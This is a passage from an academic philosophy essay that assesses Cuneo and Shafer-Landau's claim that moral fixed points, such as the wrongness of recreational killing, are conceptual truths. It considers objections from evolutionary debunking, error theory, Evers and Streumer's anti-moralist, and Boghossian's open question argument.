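Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use an idea from the philosopher Kit Fine to explain how a concept as general as *wrong* could have implications about human beings. The set that contains only Socrates contains him by its nature, and Socrates is human by his nature, so it is indirectly in the nature of the set to contain a human. They suggest that a similar chain connects *wrong* with human beings. The concept applies only to what rational agents do, rational agents form and carry out intentions, human beings are agents of this kind, and human beings are mortal and can suffer. They offer the chain only as an illustration. It shows at most that human actions are the sort of thing that can be wrong, and it does not establish that killing people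 for fun *is* wrong.

### Evolution and disagreement

The best reason Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give for accepting the fixed points is that they help to answer arguments against moral knowledge. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the idea that natural selection has shaped our moral beliefs. People who thought they ought to care for their children probably left more descendants than people who did not, and this would have been so whether or not the belief was true. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau set out the argument roughly as follows:

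1. Our concepts put no limits on what morality could require, so there are countless possible moral systems, any of which might be correct.
2. Evolution has led us to accept only a few of them.
3. If nonnaturalism is true, there is a single correct system, which does not depend on anyone's attitudes.
4. So it is extremely unlikely that evolution has led us to the correct one.
5. So if nonnaturalism is true, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our moral beliefs were mostly true.

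Street explicitly accepts the first premise. She says our concepts don't rule out that survival is bad, or that someone's having helped us is a reason to hurt them.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau deny that premise. If every moral system for beings like us must include the fixed points, then the correct one includes them, and it is not by luck that our belief in them is true. A debunker who asks for independent evidence that evolution led us to the right answer about recreational killing assumes that the right answer could have been different. On their view, this is like asking how we were lucky enough to believe that squares have four sides. They admit that evolution, upbringing and class may have distorted many of our other moral beliefs, but think we can use the fixed points to find and correct some of the errors.

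A debunker can ask whether evolution has merely made us think that these principles are conceptual truths. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau see little reason to believe this, because beliefs about which propositions are conceptual truths are too abstract for natural selection to have shaped them directly. They argue that we form these beliefs with the general powers of reasoning we also use in set theory and physics, which have proved fairly reliable. This defends our ability to classify propositions well, but the debunker doesn't need to attack that ability. If natural selection made us feel strongly that killing a child is wrong, that feeling could be why denying it seems crazy. We would then be reasoning well from misleading evidence. To exclude this, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would need to show that the denial seems crazy because we understand the concept and not because the feeling is strong.

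Boschert (2017), in *The Epistemic Status of Moral Conceptual Truths*, makes a different objection, that a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. Someone who hears a lark doesn't know that it is a lark if people nearby are imitating larks. On her account, our moral sense began with prohibitions on behaviour such as cheating and stealing, which helped people to cooperate, and our moral concepts could easily have been different. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could answer that people with different concepts would have had different beliefs, not false ones. Boschert foresees this and adds that a belief is also not knowledge if the thinker could easily have held a similar belief that was false. But if concepts make conceptual truths true, the beliefs of people with a slightly different concept would be true as well. This answers Boschert, but it raises the question of why we should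 live by our concept and not by theirs.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also use the fixed points against arguments from moral disagreement. They say such disagreement is a reason for doubt only when it occurs among people competent to judge. Millions of people think the Earth is less than 7,000 years old, but this does not make geologists' beliefs any less justified. Nearly everyone accepts the fixed points, and those who reject them have what Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call a conceptual deficiency. They lack a concept, have a poor or confused grasp of it, or fail to acknowledge something it plainly implies. So on the subject of morality, they are not the equals of those who accept the fixed points.

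The comparison with geology is not quite fair, because geologists can show people who think the Earth is young the evidence from rocks. If the fixed points need no independent support, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have no such evidence to show someone who rejects these points. They concede that they haven't proved such a person wrong. They also concede that propositions that seem evident, even on careful reflection, have sometimes turned out to be false, and that we can't rule out that the fixed points are false too.

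### If anything is wrong

Moral error theorists hold that nothing is wrong, admirable or a moral reason, so all claims to the contrary are false. This does not usually lead them to recommend acts that others consider wrong, such as killing people. They think moral judgments, like judgments that someone is a witch, ascribe a kind of property that nothing has. If the fixed points are conceptual truths, error theorists deny conceptual truths.

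Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, defend error theorists with a comparison. Perhaps no religion counts as Christianity unless it teaches that God rewards benevolence. It still isn't a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, because it isn't a conceptual truth that God exists. At most, it is a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Likewise, our concepts could guarantee at most that if anything is wrong, recreational killing is. Error theorists can accept that conditional, because it does not imply that anything is wrong.

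We saw the same split in Pauli's theory of the neutrino, where only the part without the "if" needed an experiment. If Evers and Streumer are right, it would be pointless to ask for evidence that recreational killing is worse than gratitude, but it would still make sense to ask for evidence that anything is wrong.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could ask why "unmarried men are bachelors" does not need an "if" as well. Evers and Streumer answer that an unmarried man already meets every condition for being a bachelor, whereas God rewards benevolence only if God exists. They think that recreational killings are like benevolence in this respect, because the killings are wrong only if something further is true, namely that there is such a thing as wrongness.

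Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say that being done for recreation is enough to make a killing wrong, just as being unmarried is enough to make a man a bachelor. Evers and Streumer reply by imagining an anti-moralist, who has the concept *wrong-anti* instead of *wrong*. She tries not to do what is wrong-anti and blames people who do it, as we do with wrong actions. But she takes it to be a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to *stop* people from killing for recreation. If our concept and the existence of such killings are enough to make some actions wrong, then her concept and the existence of people who prevent such killings are enough to make some actions wrong-anti. If we tell her that people should avoid what is wrong, she can answer that they should-anti avoid what is wrong-anti.

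Most nonnaturalists would say that actions really have the property of being wrong, and that nothing has the property of being wrong-anti. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could not say this if concepts alone settle the matter. Evers and Streumer conclude that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would then no longer be realists in the sense that attracts people to nonnaturalism.

*Why conceptual competence won't help the non-naturalist epistemologist* (Werner 2018) raises a worry that the anti-moralist also illustrates. Nonnaturalists have to explain why our justified moral beliefs are not true merely by accident, and one answer is that competence with moral terms guarantees that some of these beliefs are true. Werner argues that this answer leaves nonnaturalists unable to account for the robustly normative content of moral beliefs. Roughly, moral beliefs have such content if they concern what we really ought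 to do and not just what fits our practice. Competence would give the anti-moralist the same guarantee for her beliefs about what is wrong-anti, so it can't show that our beliefs are the ones to act on.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau ask why anyone should follow morality rather than "schmorality", a system that leaves out some of the fixed points. They decline to answer, partly because every kind of moral realist faces the same question. They are right about that, and it isn't clear that other nonnaturalists have a good answer, since the anti-moralist can insist that *her* properties are the real ones. But other nonnaturalists don't claim that understanding our concepts is enough to know what to do, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau need something close to that claim to reassure people worried about evolution.

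### Whether error theorists have missed something

In *The Moral Fixed Points*, a reply to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, Ingram (2015) objects to the charge that error theorists are conceptually deficient. Error theorists and nonnaturalists agree about what moral concepts are like but disagree about whether anything in the world fits them. So the charge can only be that error theorists overlook what their concepts imply, and Ingram thinks it is ad hoc without independent support.

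Cuneo and Shafer-Landau criticize the error theorists' method of rejecting very evident claims, such as that recreational killing is wrong, because of controversial ones, such as that nobody has reasons that apply regardless of what they want. Ingram answers that this is how philosophy normally works. Philosophers have denied, for controversial reasons, that time is real and that people have free will. An error theorist may begin with the usual moral intuitions, try nonnaturalism, and find the properties it posits too mysterious. He may then try to identify moral properties with natural ones, find that this doesn't preserve the intuitions either, and only then conclude that the intuitions are mistaken. This procedure is sound even if he goes wrong at some step.

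Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, replies that Ingram offers no other explanation of the four signs. Evers and Streumer do offer one. They argue that error theorists can agree that the fixed points would be necessary if true and a priori if knowable, and can say that denying them is bewildering because error theory is emotionally hard to accept. Kyriacou also proposes a milder diagnosis, that error theorists grasp the fixed points intuitively, as other people do, but their theories keep them from acknowledging what they have grasped. He calls this a "meta-conceptual" deficiency and compares it to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "theory-induced blindness".

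This is more plausible than saying that error theorists don't understand "wrong". It is close to what Boghossian says about the man in New York who refuses to believe that he has seen a fox. But a theory can correct an intuition as well as obscure it. Someone who has learned mechanics rightly resists the intuition that a bomb dropped from a plane falls straight down. We need a reason to think that the error theorists' theory is false before we can say that it has blinded them, and the diagnosis doesn't give us one.

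Ingram also goes too far in concluding that if we may deny that error theorists are conceptually deficient, we may deny that the fixed points are conceptual truths. A logician can fully understand a conceptual truth and still be argued out of it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use "deficiency" so broadly that it covers such a logician too. In that sense, calling error theorists deficient adds little to saying that they have denied a conceptual truth.

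### Boghossian's open question

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that whatever natural property we pick, we can always sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good. He concluded that goodness is not a natural property. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau accept such arguments only case by case. For example, we can sensibly ask whether an action that causes great pain might not be wrong, so being wrong is probably not the same as causing great pain. They can accept this and still deny that we can sensibly ask whether recreational killing is wrong.

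Boghossian takes Moore to have assumed that a person could fully understand any substantive moral principle and still reject it. Boghossian finds this unsatisfactory for two reasons. He doesn't think people can reject every proposition they understand, so Moore needed to explain why moral principles are special. And even if people can reject moral principles they understand, understanding those principles might still provide a good ground for accepting them.

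His own argument begins with what he takes to be the minimal content of the concept *wrong*: to say that an act is wrong is to say that it merits a distinctively moral kind of disapproval. So "if an act is wrong, it merits moral disapproval" is epistemically analytic, but also trivial. A substantive principle says which acts are wrong, for example that it is wrong to inflict severe pain on babies for fun.

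Suppose someone's concept of wrong contains more than this minimum, so that it implies that ignoring a person's pain is wrong when we could easily relieve it. Boghossian says we can grant this and still ask whether hers is the *correct* concept, the one that picks out the acts that deserve disapproval. He thinks the same question about the concept of a square would make no sense. If he is right, reflecting on a concept can't by itself justify a substantive moral principle. Either the concept is minimal and the principle doesn't follow from it, or the principle follows and we still need a reason to trust the concept.

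Boghossian concludes that substantive moral principles are synthetic a priori, as Kant thought the truths of arithmetic were. We can be justified in believing them without relying on experience, but not just by understanding them. Our justification also depends on intuition, the intellectual impression that they are true, so he calls them intuitive rather than self-evident. He thinks the moral principle about babies is as well justified as almost anything we believe, so his argument does not help error theorists. But it is reasonable to ask for evidence of the principle, and the answer is that it strikes us as obviously true.

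Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could dispute that the minimal concept is so empty. They mention Philippa Foot's argument that not just anything could count as rude, and they think that *wrong* is more like *rude* than most philosophers suppose. Perhaps someone who thought that gratitude deserved blame and slaughter deserved praise would have no idea of *moral* disapproval. Wright illustrates the view Boghossian needs with a fully coherent Caligula, whose moral opinions are utterly different from ours. On that view, Caligula understands what follows from calling something wrong as well as we do, and disagrees with us only about which things are wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would say that he is either not using "wrong" in its moral sense or making a conceptual mistake.

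Wright has doubts about where Boghossian's argument leads, because it seems to imply that the concept *wrong* stands for a property without indicating which kinds of act have it. Wright thinks the concept *water* is not a true parallel, even though people can have it without knowing that water is H₂O. We only presume that samples of water have something underlying in common, and research could have shown that they don't, whereas Boghossian treats it as settled that we know torture of the innocent to be wrong. Chemists also identified water's nature by explaining features people already used to recognize it, such as being colourless and falling as rain. If Boghossian is right, the concept *wrong* supplies no such features to explain.

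Calling our source of moral knowledge "intuition" does not explain how it works. Wright adds that Williamson has a similar problem. If Williamson agrees that we know torturing the innocent for pleasure is wrong, he has to explain what makes us reliable about it, whether or not there are intellectual seemings.

Wright also doubts that the argument covers every normative concept. If someone accepts one proposition and agrees that a second follows logically from it, but keeps refusing to accept the second, the concept of managing one's beliefs rationally seems to imply that she is doing it badly. It would be strange to reply that this may be an incorrect concept of rationality. If some principles of rationality are part of the concept of rationality, Boghossian has not shown that principles about knowledge can't be part of the concept of knowledge.

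### What would settle the two cases

We can learn something about the form of the Gettier verdict by telling people the same story with different details. If they hear that a real applicant in Smith's situation had been told about the coins, and say they were wrong about Smith, Williamson's counterfactual fits their verdict well. If they say this is a different story, Ichikawa and Jarvis are probably closer to the truth. The second response seems much more likely.

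A harder question is whether it makes sense to ask if a concept of knowledge that excludes lucky cases like Smith's is the correct one. Imagine a community that applies its word "knows" to every justified true belief, and uses it as we use ours, to decide whom to trust and when to stop investigating. We would probably translate it as "know", just as we take Ayer to have been talking about knowledge. If we think that they merely have a slightly different concept, then our verdict about Smith may come from understanding ours, but we learn only about that concept from it. If we think that they are *mistaken* about Smith, our verdict is substantive, and understanding is not enough to justify it. The corresponding question about truth is easier, because a community that applied its word to false beliefs that everyone shared would surely mean something else by it, such as being certain.

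Translation is also a useful test for the moral case. In *The Language of Morals*, R. M. Hare (1952) imagined a missionary who finds that the cannibals on an island have a word they use to commend people, as he uses "good", but apply it to those who collect the most scalps. Hare thought the missionary should translate it as "good" and conclude that he and the cannibals disagree. That supports Boghossian, since no translator would use "square" for a word that people applied only to triangles. But the cannibals presumably share many of the missionary's other opinions, such as that parents should feed their children. If a people shared none of our moral opinions, the translator might well doubt that the word was a moral one, which would support Cuneo and Shafer-Landau.

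A moral system may therefore have to include some of the fixed points without having to include any particular one. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau come close to this view when they say that someone who rejects a few of them is a less competent moral thinker, and that only someone who rejects many is not thinking about morality at all. But a requirement to accept most of the fixed points would not by itself justify the belief that recreational killing is wrong, because a person could meet it while leaving that principle out.

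Even if translators agreed that every moral system must condemn recreational killing, this would show only what we can call "morality". The anti-moralist could accept this and go on blaming people who save the victims. To show that she is mistaken, we need a reason to think that the victims don't deserve to die for someone's amusement. Boghossian's reason is that this is obvious when we think about it, but Evers and Streumer's anti-moralist would say the same about her own principle. We would need an explanation of why our sense of what is obvious is more reliable than hers, and neither Boghossian nor Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have provided one.
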